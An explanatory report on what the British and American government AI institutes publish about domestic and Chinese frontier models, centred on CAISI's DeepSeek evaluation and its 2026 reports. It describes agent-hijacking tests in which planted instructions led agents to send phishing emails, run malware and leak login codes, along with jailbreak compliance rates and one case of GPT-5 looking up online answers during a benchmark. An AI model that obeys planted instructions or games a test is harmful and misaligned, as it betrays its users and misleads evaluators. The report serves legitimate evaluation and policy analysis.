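# What the British and American government AI institutes publish about home and Chinese frontier models

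## The two institutes, their mandates and how candour can be compared

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that test frontier models, the most capable AI systems of the day, for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Both began in 2023 as an "AI Safety Institute" and dropped the word "safety" in 2025. They depend on voluntary agreements with developers for access to leading models before release. Each institute publishes some of its findings, but how much it publishes, and how bluntly, has varied with whose model it tested.

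An institute may be gentle about a model for at least two reasons. One is access dependence, meaning that the institute relies on the developer for the next model, information or technical help, and so has a reason to keep the company happy. The other is its mandate, the tasks and priorities set by ministers or the White House, which may point its criticism elsewhere. Telling the two apart takes care because the institutes also differ in money, political standing and which companies count as domestic.

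### Where they sit and what they can demand

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so it answers to a cabinet minister. It describes itself as a research organisation. It has over 100 technical staff, including senior people who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and it offers recruits "priority access to top models". Developers decide whether to grant that access, since AISI is not a regulator and cannot make a company hand over a model.

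CAISI sits a layer further down, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. As MeriTalk recounts, President Biden created its predecessor by executive order in 2023, and in June 2026 Congress had still not written the centre into law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would do so. The House science committee approved it unanimously that month. The bill would also rename the centre again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, keeping the same initials. It would not make cooperation compulsory; the committee's summary, *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation*, refers to strengthening "voluntary collaboration between government and industry".

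The White House has taken the same position. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order on AI and cybersecurity. According to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), it "encourages" developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of access before a release. Earlier drafts had asked for 90 days. The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), opens by crediting American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". So testing a model before the public can use it (pre-deployment testing) still needs the developer's cooperation in both countries.

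### Two renamings and the reasons ministers gave

Peter Kyle, then Britain's Technology Secretary, announced the British institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, says the name reflects a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications": chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office on these crimes. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

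Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said the focus had been on security from the start. Kyle told Parliament much the same in a written statement, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025). These assurances are slightly at odds with a press release about a reset, but Kyle (2025) made the scope clearer ten days later in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee. Other programmes in the department would deal with bias. AISI would still consider the possibility that dangers come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them, a subject that a narrow idea of "security" might have excluded.

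"A security risk is a security risk, no matter where it comes from," Kyle wrote in the letter, and he had therefore told the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". This instruction binds the institute but not the developers. AISI's political instructions, at least the public ones, don't favour testing one country's models over another's.

The American announcement on 3 June 2025 had a different tone. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and said, "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." In the next sentence, he promised that commercial AI systems would "remain secure to our national security standards". Carvao (2025), writing the following day, called the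 language "somewhat contradictory", which seems fair because Lutnick had dismissed standards set in the name of national security and then committed the centre to uphold some.

Observers disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* described a move towards the administration's light-touch approach. It contrasted this with the plans of Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, who in March 2024 had talked about reducing the risks of models and about watermarks to tell synthetic content from real. The tasks the department published with Lutnick's statement are better evidence of what changed than the statement itself.

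### What CAISI's mandate contains

There are six tasks. CAISI is to:

- develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry to write voluntary standards;
- make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and lead unclassified tests of capabilities that may threaten the country's security, concentrating on "demonstrable risks", for example from cyberattacks, biological agents or chemical arms;
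- assess the capabilities of American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign systems, and the state of international competition in AI;
- assess the security vulnerabilities and "malign foreign influence" that may come with the use of adversaries' systems, including backdoors (hidden ways to control or subvert a system);
- work with the defence, energy and homeland security departments, the intelligence agencies and others on methods and evaluations;
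- represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", and help to secure American dominance of international AI standards.

CAISI's third task is to measure what American and adversary systems can do, but its fourth, to look for vulnerabilities and covert behaviour, mentions only adversaries' systems. CAISI can still look for faults in American systems, since the same release mentions identifying "vulnerabilities and threats within systems developed in the U.S. and abroad", and the second task plainly covers dangerous capabilities in American models. Still, a civil servant could cite the fourth task to justify a public report on the flaws of a Chinese model, and would have no equivalent line to cite for an American one.

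None of the six tasks requires CAISI to publish an evaluation of any model, and two of its roles give it reasons to be less candid about American companies. The department made CAISI "industry's primary point of contact" in the government and asked it to argue against foreign regulation of American technology. Foreign regulators could use a frank public account of an American model's failures to counter CAISI's arguments. The task list doesn't show whether this concern has ever stopped a report.

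### The name CAISSI

The centre got its third name in autumn 2026. On 29 September Trump signed the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order that replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, across the executive branch. The Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence* says the new term better captures the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (2026) reports that SI means whatever American law already defines as AI, and that existing rules, contracts and grants keep the old wording. The term does not refer to a more powerful class of system. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress. Compton's *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026)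 distinguishes the order from an accord on super intelligence that technology executives signed at about the same time.

CAISI thus became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the same six tasks in almost the same words, but replaces "AI" with "SI" and drops a few references to NIST's Information Technology Laboratory. The centre's pre-order assessments of Chinese models use the name CAISI, which is still the more familiar one.

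### Money and political distance

In November 2026 the Associated Press reported, in a story that ran as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), that CAISI has $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. That would put AISI at roughly $80 million. The American figure is a ceiling, as Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in commerce justice and science bill* quotes the congressional wording as "up to $10,000,000", in a year when NIST as a whole received $1.85 billion. Obernolte's bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, which he called "insufficient". According to Roll Call, he proposed an amendment for $100 million instead, then withdrew it, conceding that nobody yet knew what the job would cost.

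A budget this small could explain why CAISI publishes less than AISI overall. It does much less to explain a difference between Chinese and American models within CAISI's own output, since the same staff and the same money have to cover both. (Negotiating access does take time, which a downloadable model spares the tester, so the effect isn't zero.)

The centre has also been short of leadership. In April 2026 a new director lost the job within days of getting it. The successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. Two former officials told the Associated Press, on condition of anonymity, that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. By then CAISI had also stopped publishing some of its work. Critics of the new arrangement fear that officials could alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Others think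 that being closer to the president might bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. AISI is also close to politics, as a directorate inside a minister's department, but its minister's instructions on what to test are public.

### Home developers, partner developers and open models

A home developer is a company based in the institute's own country. For CAISI, that covers most of the companies at the frontier, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI. For AISI, it covers only Google DeepMind, which both institutes can claim because it has its headquarters in London and an American owner. Nearly every leading Western model is therefore foreign to AISI.

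A partner developer is a company, based in any country, that gives an institute access under a voluntary agreement. CAISI's partners are its home developers. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to work with its predecessor, and Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI* reports three more agreements on 5 May 2026. AISI's partners are mostly American.

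Models also differ in how much testing them depends on the developer's permission. The developer of an open-weight model releases its trained parameters, or "weights", for download, as the Chinese company Z.ai did with GLM-5.2 in June 2026. Anyone with enough computing power can then run the model, test it and publish the results. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers. Outsiders can still test a closed model after release, as any customer could, but only the developer can give them an early version or one with the safeguards switched off.

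Open models are not far behind closed ones in ability. AISI found that the Chinese open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. An institute that lost all its partners could therefore still test capable models, but they would be several months behind the frontier, and it could not test any before release.

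CAISI's record is hard to interpret on its own because the American and Chinese models it assesses differ in several ways at once. The flagship American models are closed and come from domestic companies that are CAISI's partners. The Chinese models come from companies that have no testing agreement with CAISI, in a country that Washington treats as an adversary, and their weights can mostly be downloaded. If CAISI is harsher about the Chinese models, any of these differences might be the reason. AISI's record is more informative, because OpenAI and Anthropic are foreign companies to it but also partners. If AISI is gentle with them, loyalty to a national champion can't explain much of that, but its dependence on them for access could.

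The comparison is not a clean experiment, though, because the British government wants more from these companies than models to test. In the same press release that renamed the institute, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic on public services, scientific research and economic growth, negotiated by its new Sovereign AI unit. It said it would seek further agreements with leading AI companies to help in "turbocharging productivity". It then announced one with OpenAI, under a headline about the company expanding its UK office and working with government departments. The government also has a partnership with Google DeepMind, and AISI itself has signed a research memorandum with the company.

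These agreements give British ministers an economic reason to stay on good terms with American developers, in addition to AISI's need for access. They don't require favourable test results, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in the 2025 announcement that the company would keep working with AISI on evaluations. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle treated growth and safety as one aim. He rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists", set out hopes for growth, and then said that none of it was possible without dealing with the risks. On that view, a critical test report helps the industry because people won't adopt what they don't trust, though an official about to announce an investment might disagree.

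### Five questions for every case

"Candour" is too vague a standard for comparing a 20-page report on one model with a single sentence in a company's release notes, so the comparison here uses five narrower questions.

1. **Who published the result?** Sometimes the institute does. Sometimes the public learns of government testing only from the company whose model the institute tested, which makes it a developer-reported finding. Such a finding may be perfectly accurate, but the company has chosen what to include and how to word it.
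2. **Does the publication name the model?** A named finding is one that the institute publishes itself and ties to an identified model. An aggregated finding is a trend, a range or a result for a set of unnamed models. Aggregates can tell a government how fast capabilities are growing. They are little help to a hospital deciding which model to buy.
3. **Does it give numbers and methods?** A success rate means little without the number of attempts, the tools the model had and the state of its safeguards. With those details, other researchers can repeat the test or dispute it.
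4. **When did it appear, relative to the model's release?** A warning on release day can change what users do. The same warning eight months later may concern a model that the company has already replaced. Delay can have a good reason, since publishing a way round a model's safeguards before the developer has repaired them would help attackers.
5. **Does it state weaknesses plainly?** Some publications say that an institute tested a model and that the work was valuable, and leave it there. Others say what the model did wrong and how often.

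The answers may differ, and combining them into one score would hide those differences. An institute can publish an exact and damning figure about a model it won't name, or name a model on the day of release but say almost nothing about it. Silence is the hardest to judge because an institute that publishes nothing about a model may have found nothing, may never have tested it, or may be withholding a serious problem while the developer fixes it.

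Candour is also different from accuracy and fairness. A report can name the model, publish every number and be scathing throughout, yet still mislead if the testers chose a flattering rival for comparison or tested the two models under different conditions. The third question is partly meant to identify such cases.

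## The American report on DeepSeek, September 2025

On 30 September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of three models from DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose open-weight model R1 had drawn worldwide attention that January. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) described it as the first comprehensive government assessment of DeepSeek against leading American models. The evaluation is candid by most standards. CAISI published it under its own name, identified the models, gave figures and methods, and stated DeepSeek's weaknesses bluntly. The evaluation was late only for R1, which had been public for about eight months.

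CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 (a 28 May update to R1), and V3.1, the most capable of the three. The American models were OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini (a smaller, cheaper version), and gpt-oss (an open-weight model), and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. CAISI used 19 benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for scoring models. Some were public, and CAISI had built others privately with universities and federal agencies.

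Most people learned of the results from a NIST press release, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, which summarized a long technical report in six key findings. The press release also quoted Commerce Secretary Lutnick as saying that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". The claims in the technical report, the press release and Lutnick's statement differ in strength, and much of the argument about the evaluation comes from treating the three as one text.

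### The instruction from the White House

The evaluation stems from America's AI Action Plan, which the Trump administration issued on 23 July 2025. In the plan (archived by AGORA as *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025), the administration instructed CAISI to "conduct research and, as appropriate, publish evaluations" of Chinese frontier models, checking them for censorship and for agreement with the talking points of the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). The instruction appears in a chapter on free speech and "American values", beside a rule that federal agencies should buy only from developers whose models are free of "top-down ideological bias".

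That covers only the censorship part of the DeepSeek report. The basis for the rest is a later chapter on national security, which repeats the tasks CAISI was given in June, to compare American and adversary systems and to search adversaries' systems for backdoors and other weaknesses.

The national security chapter also covers American models. CAISI is to evaluate frontier systems for security risks "in partnership with frontier AI developers", but the passage does not mention publication. So from July CAISI had a written instruction that favoured publishing on Chinese models, but it still had no comparable instruction for American ones.

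The phrase "as appropriate" formally leaves CAISI some discretion. NIST dropped it from its press release, along with the words about party talking points, and wrote that the plan directs CAISI to "conduct research and publish evaluations" of Chinese models. This change turns an optional study of propaganda into a general duty to publish. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, had read the instruction more narrowly, as an order to check Chinese models for alignment with party directives. The newsletter ChinaTalk, which had run such tests since early 2023, welcomed the government taking them up. But ChinaTalk's *Trump's AI Action Plan* also asked whether declaring any model objectively truthful might itself be "a social engineering agenda".

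### Which models the headline figures describe

The six key findings do not all concern the same models, and the press release is not always explicit about which ones it means.

| Part | DeepSeek model | American comparison | Headline finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | V3.1 | Best American model tested | American model ahead on almost every benchmark, solving over 20% more software and cyber tasks |
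| Cost | V3.1 | GPT-5-mini | American model 35% cheaper on average for similar performance |
| Agent hijacking | R1-0528 | GPT-5 and Opus 4 | DeepSeek agents 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions |
| Jailbreaking | R1-0528 | "U.S. reference models" | DeepSeek complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, American models with 8% |
| Censorship | DeepSeek's models as a group | "U.S. reference models" | Four times as many inaccurate and misleading CCP narratives |
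| Adoption | DeepSeek's models as a group | None | Downloads up nearly 1,000% since January 2025 |

The American results in the table come from different models. GPT-5 accounts for much of the lead in performance, the low price is GPT-5-mini's, and the baseline for resistance to hijacking combines GPT-5 and Opus 4. A company that chose GPT-5-mini to save 35% would not get GPT-5's performance, and the 12-fold ratio for hijacking does not cover GPT-5-mini.

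CAISI also changed the DeepSeek model from row to row, in DeepSeek's favour. V3.1 was DeepSeek's best performer and R1-0528 its most secure model, so the security figures show DeepSeek at its best. The choice of rivals matters most when the findings are combined, as in the opening line of the press release, which describes DeepSeek as behind "in performance, cost, security and adoption".

### Performance and cost

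The widest gaps were in cybersecurity and software engineering. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) gives scores for two public benchmarks. On Cybench, which consists of 40 hacking exercises, V3.1 scored 40% and GPT-5 scored 74%. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real past faults in open-source software, V3.1 scored 55%, while GPT-5 and other American systems scored 63 to 67%. The gaps were narrower for question answering and some knowledge tests, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*, and V3.1 was clearly better at software engineering than DeepSeek's earlier models.

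Solutions to the Cybench exercises are on the internet, which may have slightly inflated GPT-5's lead. When CAISI checked transcripts of its own tests for cheating, it found three cases of GPT-5 using an online answer and none for R1 or R1-0528. Each exercise is worth 2.5 points, so even if all three answers counted towards the published score, they would account for at most 7.5 points of GPT-5's 34-point lead.

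Scores on such tests also depend on the set-up. CAISI's software engineering results were often lower than those developers had reported for their own models. According to Daily Security Review, CAISI attributed this to differences in the agents' tools and token budgets (tokens are the units of text that a model reads and writes), random variation and changes in the data. That is a good reason, whatever one thinks of the tester, to prefer results from one tester running every model over companies' own claims.

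The cost finding surprised people more, because DeepSeek was famous for being cheap. A model with a low list price per token can still be expensive if it needs many attempts. CAISI compared the total cost of completing the tasks, including retries and tool use. It paired V3.1 with GPT-5-mini because they performed similarly, and GPT-5-mini cost 35% less on average across the 13 performance benchmarks.

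Eric Hartford, who makes the Dolphin series of uncensored open models, attacked the whole evaluation in his essay *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, dismissing the cost finding as an allegation with "no methodology provided". This is wrong, since the technical report explains how CAISI chose the pair and acknowledges that the match is imperfect. An article on CryptoRank raises better objections. CAISI used the prices that companies charge for access over the internet, but anyone can download DeepSeek's weights and run them without paying DeepSeek. They would still need hardware, and for many users renting it would cost more than buying access from a company that keeps its machines busy. But the 35% figure is of little use to an organisation that already owns the hardware.

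The same article, citing the testing firm Artificial Analysis, pointed out that DeepSeek had just released newer models with about the same performance at less than half the price. If a batch of tasks cost $100 with V3.1 and $65 with GPT-5-mini, a newer DeepSeek model that used as many tokens as V3.1 would do it for under $50, making it cheaper than GPT-5-mini. It was reasonable for CAISI not to test models that came out as it was finishing, but its press release said in the present tense that "DeepSeek models cost more to use than comparable U.S. models", a broad claim to base on one pair. In May 2026 CAISI reported that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper than its American counterpart on five of seven benchmarks, which counts against the idea that CAISI arranges its cost comparisons to suit American companies.

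### Hijacking and jailbreaking

Agent hijacking means hiding instructions in material that an AI agent reads, so that the agent acts for an attacker and against its own user. For example, a user might ask an agent to sort emails, one of which contains a line telling it to forward the user's passwords.

CAISI had developed its approach to these tests on an American model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It attacked agents running on the model using AgentDojo, an open-source framework from researchers at ETH Zurich. AgentDojo simulates four settings in which people might use agents: an office workspace, travel booking, Slack messaging and banking. Each scenario combines a legitimate task with an attacker's planted instruction, and the attack succeeds if the agent carries out that instruction. CAISI added more damaging goals, including running an attacker's code, stealing a database and sending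 phishing emails.

In the DeepSeek evaluation's simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and handed over login credentials. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow the malicious instructions than those built on GPT-5 and Opus 4. Ticong reports that R1 tried to send away two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for American models. Daily Security Review reports that in one set of tests, V3.1 wrote phishing emails in 48% of hijacking attempts, while the leading American model wrote none.

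A jailbreak is a prompt or method that the user of a model, acting as the attacker, employs to make it answer a request it was trained to refuse. CAISI used a well-known jailbreaking technique to put overtly malicious requests to the models, on subjects including harmful biology, hacking and other cybercrime. R1-0528 complied with 94% of them, and the American reference models with 8%. CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek* cites a similar result from earlier in the year, when R1 blocked none of the harmful prompts in a test by the network company Cisco.

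The main objection to both results is that the models were not tested under the same conditions. GPT-5 and Opus 4 run on their makers' servers, where system-level safeguards (filters and classifiers around the model) can block harmful requests that the model itself would answer. CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights on its own machines, where the only safeguards were the refusals DeepSeek had trained into them. CAISI could have run only DeepSeek's models and gpt-oss from local weights, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not release the weights of the others, although Ticong writes that it ran all the models this way. Part of the gap between 94% and 8% might therefore reflect filters that any company deploying DeepSeek could add. Hartford recommends adding them and attributes the rest of the gap to DeepSeek having spent less on safety training.

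CAISI compared DeepSeek with one other open model, gpt-oss, although Hartford complained that it "didn't compare to other open models". That comparison is the best evidence on how much the filters matter, and it suggests that they can't explain the gap in jailbreaking. The technical report says that DeepSeek's models helped with a majority of the malicious requests under the jailbreak, while the American models, including gpt-oss, did not. OpenAI had evidently trained more resistance into a downloadable model than DeepSeek had. Hartford calls the larger version of gpt-oss "hilariously easy to jailbreak", which may be true for someone who knows more jailbreaks than the one CAISI used, but the essay offers no measurements.

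The report makes a weaker claim about hijacking, that gpt-oss "matched or exceeded" the robustness of all the DeepSeek models. R1-0528 could therefore have done just as well. The 12-fold ratio applies only to the two closed American models, so some of what the press release presents as a difference between China and the United States could be a difference between open models and the best closed ones. Hartford's question about the missing models, such as Meta's Llama and France's Mistral, is fair here, because a single open rival from one of the world's richest AI companies is weak evidence of how DeepSeek compares with open models in general.

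One can also defend the unequal terms, because CAISI compared the models roughly as users find them. People who use GPT-5 get its filters, while people who download DeepSeek get none unless they add them. This defence works well for hijacking, where the user is at risk. It is weaker for jailbreaking, because a criminal who downloads a model, whether DeepSeek or gpt-oss, can get round its refusals without clever prompts. CAISI itself made this point about Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in July 2026, when it said that people who host such a model themselves can circumvent its safeguards.

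CAISI could test gpt-oss without OpenAI's permission, just as it tested DeepSeek. But the evaluation uses gpt-oss only as a comparison, and none of the six key findings is about gpt-oss's weaknesses.

### Party narratives and the missing American test

For the censorship test, CAISI wrote 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, and asked them in English and Chinese. It then checked the answers against a list of CCP narratives that it considered inaccurate or misleading. That December, CAISI (2025) used an expanded version of the test on another Chinese model and called the result a "CCP alignment score", which is the average percentage of the party's talking points that a model agrees with when asked a question from the set.

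DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many of these narratives as the American models did, though the rates were fairly low. Ticong gives 5% for V3.1 in English and 12% in Chinese, against 2 to 3% for the American models. On those figures, V3.1 was about twice as likely as an American model to repeat the party line in English and at least four times as likely in Chinese.

Other researchers have found the same tendency by other means. Three months before CAISI's report, China Media Project (2025) used data from the non-profit SpeechMap to show that R1-0528 was the most strictly controlled model DeepSeek had yet released. When asked about sensitive subjects, it repeatedly gave stock answers like those in Chinese state media. CAISI also found this model the most secure of the three, so DeepSeek had apparently tightened control over its behaviour in other ways too. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and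 the spillover effects of political alignment* tested DeepSeek with questions about other countries and found that it switched to CCP messaging in about a quarter of its answers on politically sensitive topics. This doesn't contradict CAISI's figure of 5%, because the two studies used different measures.

Hartford's complaint about this part is that "they didn't test U.S. models for U.S. bias." CAISI did give the American models the same test, which produced the 2 to 3% figure, but every question was about China. It did not measure how often any of the seven models repeated Washington's version of American wars, elections or surveillance. The result therefore shows that DeepSeek's models are more inclined than American ones to repeat Beijing's line on China, but not that they are more politically slanted overall.

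How much this matters depends on the purpose of the test. China regulates what AI models may say, and Hartford accepts that DeepSeek is subject to censorship law. A government that wants to know whether a foreign state's censorship reaches its citizens through a product doesn't need any American comparison beyond the one CAISI used. But a buyer in India or Brazil, choosing between American and Chinese suppliers, would want to know about both. CAISI answered the question in the Action Plan, which was only about Chinese models. Hartford adds that a political slant "is not a security vulnerability", and this seems right for most uses, although the press release lists censorship and security together as risks to developers, consumers and the nation.

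### Adoption

CAISI's last measure was how widely people use DeepSeek. Downloads of its models from model-sharing platforms had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025. The increase looks large partly because it is measured from the month in which R1 made the company famous. Downloads are also an imprecise measure of use, since a single copy may serve a million people or go unused.

On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests on to many different models, V3.1 handled 97.5 million queries in its first four weeks. Ticong reports that this was about 25% more than the American open-weight model in the comparison received in its first month. By some measures, modified versions of Chinese models on public platforms also outnumbered the contributions of the major American providers combined. DeepSeek was popular among people who build on open models, so the press release's claim that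 it lagged behind American models in adoption must refer to the wider market, including closed products.

Hartford thinks that counting downloads while warning about national security is the evaluation's central deception. Someone who uses DeepSeek's app sends data to servers in China, whereas someone who runs the weights on their own computer sends no data to anyone, and the growth in downloads reflects this safer kind of use. The distinction is correct and important, but the weaknesses that CAISI measured are in the weights, so every copy has them. An agent built on R1-0528 is as easy to hijack on a user's own computer as on a server in China. Hartford also stresses that the evaluation contains no evidence of backdoors or spyware. CAISI claims none in its key findings, although the Action Plan had directed it to consider the possibility.

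### From the findings to "dangerous and shortsighted"

Daily Security Review quotes the technical report as saying that the growing use of these models "may pose a risk", and notes that CAISI's researchers described their findings as preliminary and limited to the areas they tested. The press release also uses "may", but its headings state the findings without qualification, such as "DeepSeek models advance Chinese Communist Party (CCP) narratives".

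Lutnick went much further in the statement that NIST published, saying that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", and that this weakness showed why relying on foreign AI is dangerous. CAISI had tested only one foreign company, so its results can't support a warning about foreign AI in general, which includes French models as well as Chinese ones. "Trailing far behind" is a fair description of DeepSeek's results on Cybench, but it overstates the narrower gaps in question answering.

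Supporters outside government stretched the results in a similar way. Divyansh Kaushik of the advisory firm Beacon Global Strategies told Axios that the evaluation confirmed old warnings that Chinese models are "easier to subvert", more likely to push party narratives, and spreading fast. "It's like Huawei on steroids," he said. The evidence supports each of those points for DeepSeek, but it did not yet cover other Chinese developers.

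Hartford, at the other extreme, called the evaluation a "political hit piece disguised as science". But Hartford accepts that DeepSeek's models are easier to jailbreak and sometimes repeat the Chinese government's positions, and bases much of the case for a political motive on the Action Plan and Lutnick's words. Those are good evidence of why the government wanted the evaluation and how it hoped people would read it, but not that CAISI's staff measured anything wrongly. Tests of jailbreaking and censorship by people with no part in the Action Plan also support CAISI's findings.

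Representative Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, told Axios he hoped the evaluation would win more bipartisan support for the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act. None of the six key findings measured whether the app sends data to China, which is the obvious worry about having it on an official's phone.

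## American and joint assessments of Chinese models in 2026

CAISI's next report on a Chinese model after DeepSeek was a short, dry evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, published on 12 December 2025. CAISI called it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, but "only a modest improvement" on DeepSeek V3.1. Both models solved 40% of the Cybench hacking exercises. In one mathematics test Kimi K2 Thinking scored 93%, slightly above GPT-5. Kimi agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. CAISI left out the hijacking and jailbreaking tests that had produced the most damaging figures about DeepSeek. No minister commented on the report.

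Four more reports followed in 2026, on DeepSeek V4 Pro (1 May), Z.ai's GLM-5.2 (17 July), Moonshot's Kimi K3 (23 July, jointly with AISI) and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 (17 September). NIST's list of the centre's publications shows no later report as of early December. The last three reports appeared after an order in June 2026 to stop publishing reviews of American models. CAISI had also become much faster, reporting on GLM-5.2 a month after its release and on Kimi K3 after a week, compared with eight months for R1.

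### DeepSeek V4 Pro

DeepSeek's own test results put V4 Pro about two months behind the American frontier, level with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. CAISI (2026) put the model about eight months behind, level with GPT-5.

The choice of tests explains the difference. Two of the nine benchmarks in CAISI's suite were not public. One was a restricted set of abstract reasoning puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. The other was PortBench, in which a model must rewrite a command-line program in a different programming language. Developers cannot train a model on problems they have never seen, even by accident, so such tests give a better idea of how the model will handle new work.

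CAISI says it committed to its whole benchmark suite before it had any results, which would mean it did not pick the tests that made DeepSeek look worst. One of its charts shows only benchmarks on which DeepSeek's V4 Pro trails, but its main table includes those on which the model did well. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on four of the nine benchmarks, all in mathematics or science, by between one and five percentage points. It lost by much more on the ARC puzzles (46% to 63%), PortBench (44% to 60%) and CTF-Archive, a set of difficult hacking exercises (32% to 46%). The "eight months behind" figure is therefore an average of near-parity in some subjects and a long lag in others.

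CAISI also compared costs more carefully than in 2025. It looked for an American model that was neither much weaker than V4 Pro nor much more expensive per token, and only GPT-5.4 mini qualified. It then compared the cost of running each model on tasks that both had solved. V4 Pro ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive, depending on the benchmark, and CAISI listed V4 Pro's cost advantage among its key findings.

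### How the capability scale works

To say that one model is eight months behind another, CAISI first has to combine scores from many tests into one number. It borrows a method called item response theory from the design of school and psychological exams. The models are the students and the benchmark tasks are the questions. Each model has an unknown ability, θ, and each task an unknown difficulty, δ. The method assumes that the chance of success depends only on the difference between them:

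p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimates the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties by finding the values that best fit the results of 35 models on 15 or 16 benchmarks. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it.

CAISI then converts the abilities into points, as in chess ratings. Each additional 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by ten. A model that solves half of a set of tasks has odds of 1. A model rated 400 points higher has odds of 10, so it solves 10 of every 11 tasks, or about 91%. The V4 Pro report says that 200 points triple the odds, which is the same scale, since the square root of ten is about 3.2.

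Strictly, that holds only if the tasks are equally hard. Suppose the weaker model solves 91% of the easy half of the tasks and 9% of the hard half, or 50% overall. A stronger model with ten times the odds of solving each task solves 99% of the easy half and 50% of the hard half, or about 75% overall. A gap in ratings can therefore look larger than the gap in percentages it came from. CAISI rated V4 Pro at 800 and GPT-5.5 at 1,260, and a difference of 460 points multiplies the odds by about 14. On the ARC puzzles, however, GPT-5.5 scored 79% and V4 Pro 46%, so GPT-5.5's odds were only about four times as high.

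CAISI calculates the lag in months from a chart of ratings against release dates. It draws one trend line for American models and one for Chinese models, using only models that beat every earlier model from the same country. It then finds the date when the American line reached a Chinese model's rating.

The single rating doesn't show how a model's performance varies by subject, and it depends on how the subjects are weighted. The V4 Pro report weighted five subjects equally, so the ARC puzzles, the only test of abstract reasoning, counted as much as three mathematics tests together. The report on GLM-5.2 two months later has no ARC result and adds a new cyber benchmark, so it would be unwise to subtract a rating in one report from a rating in the other.

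### GLM-5.2: weaker than its maker said, and harder to hijack

CAISI (2026) says it finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July and released it on 17 July. The full report, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), is dated 8 July but gives Z.ai's market value as of 17 July, so someone was still editing it on the day it came out.

CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was "probably" the most capable open-weight model at its release. CAISI found it similar overall to GPT-5.2, an American model six months older, and similar on cyber tasks to Opus 4.6, which was four months older. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 for coding. CAISI cited that claim and responded that GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than even Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

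CAISI tested the models' security with HijackEval, a new hijacking test it had built. In the test, an agent works through simulated emails, calendar entries and documents, some containing an attacker's instructions. CAISI took 31 attacks publicly available online and chose the one that worked best against each model for each kind of task. Surprisingly, none of the attacks ever hijacked GLM-5.2.

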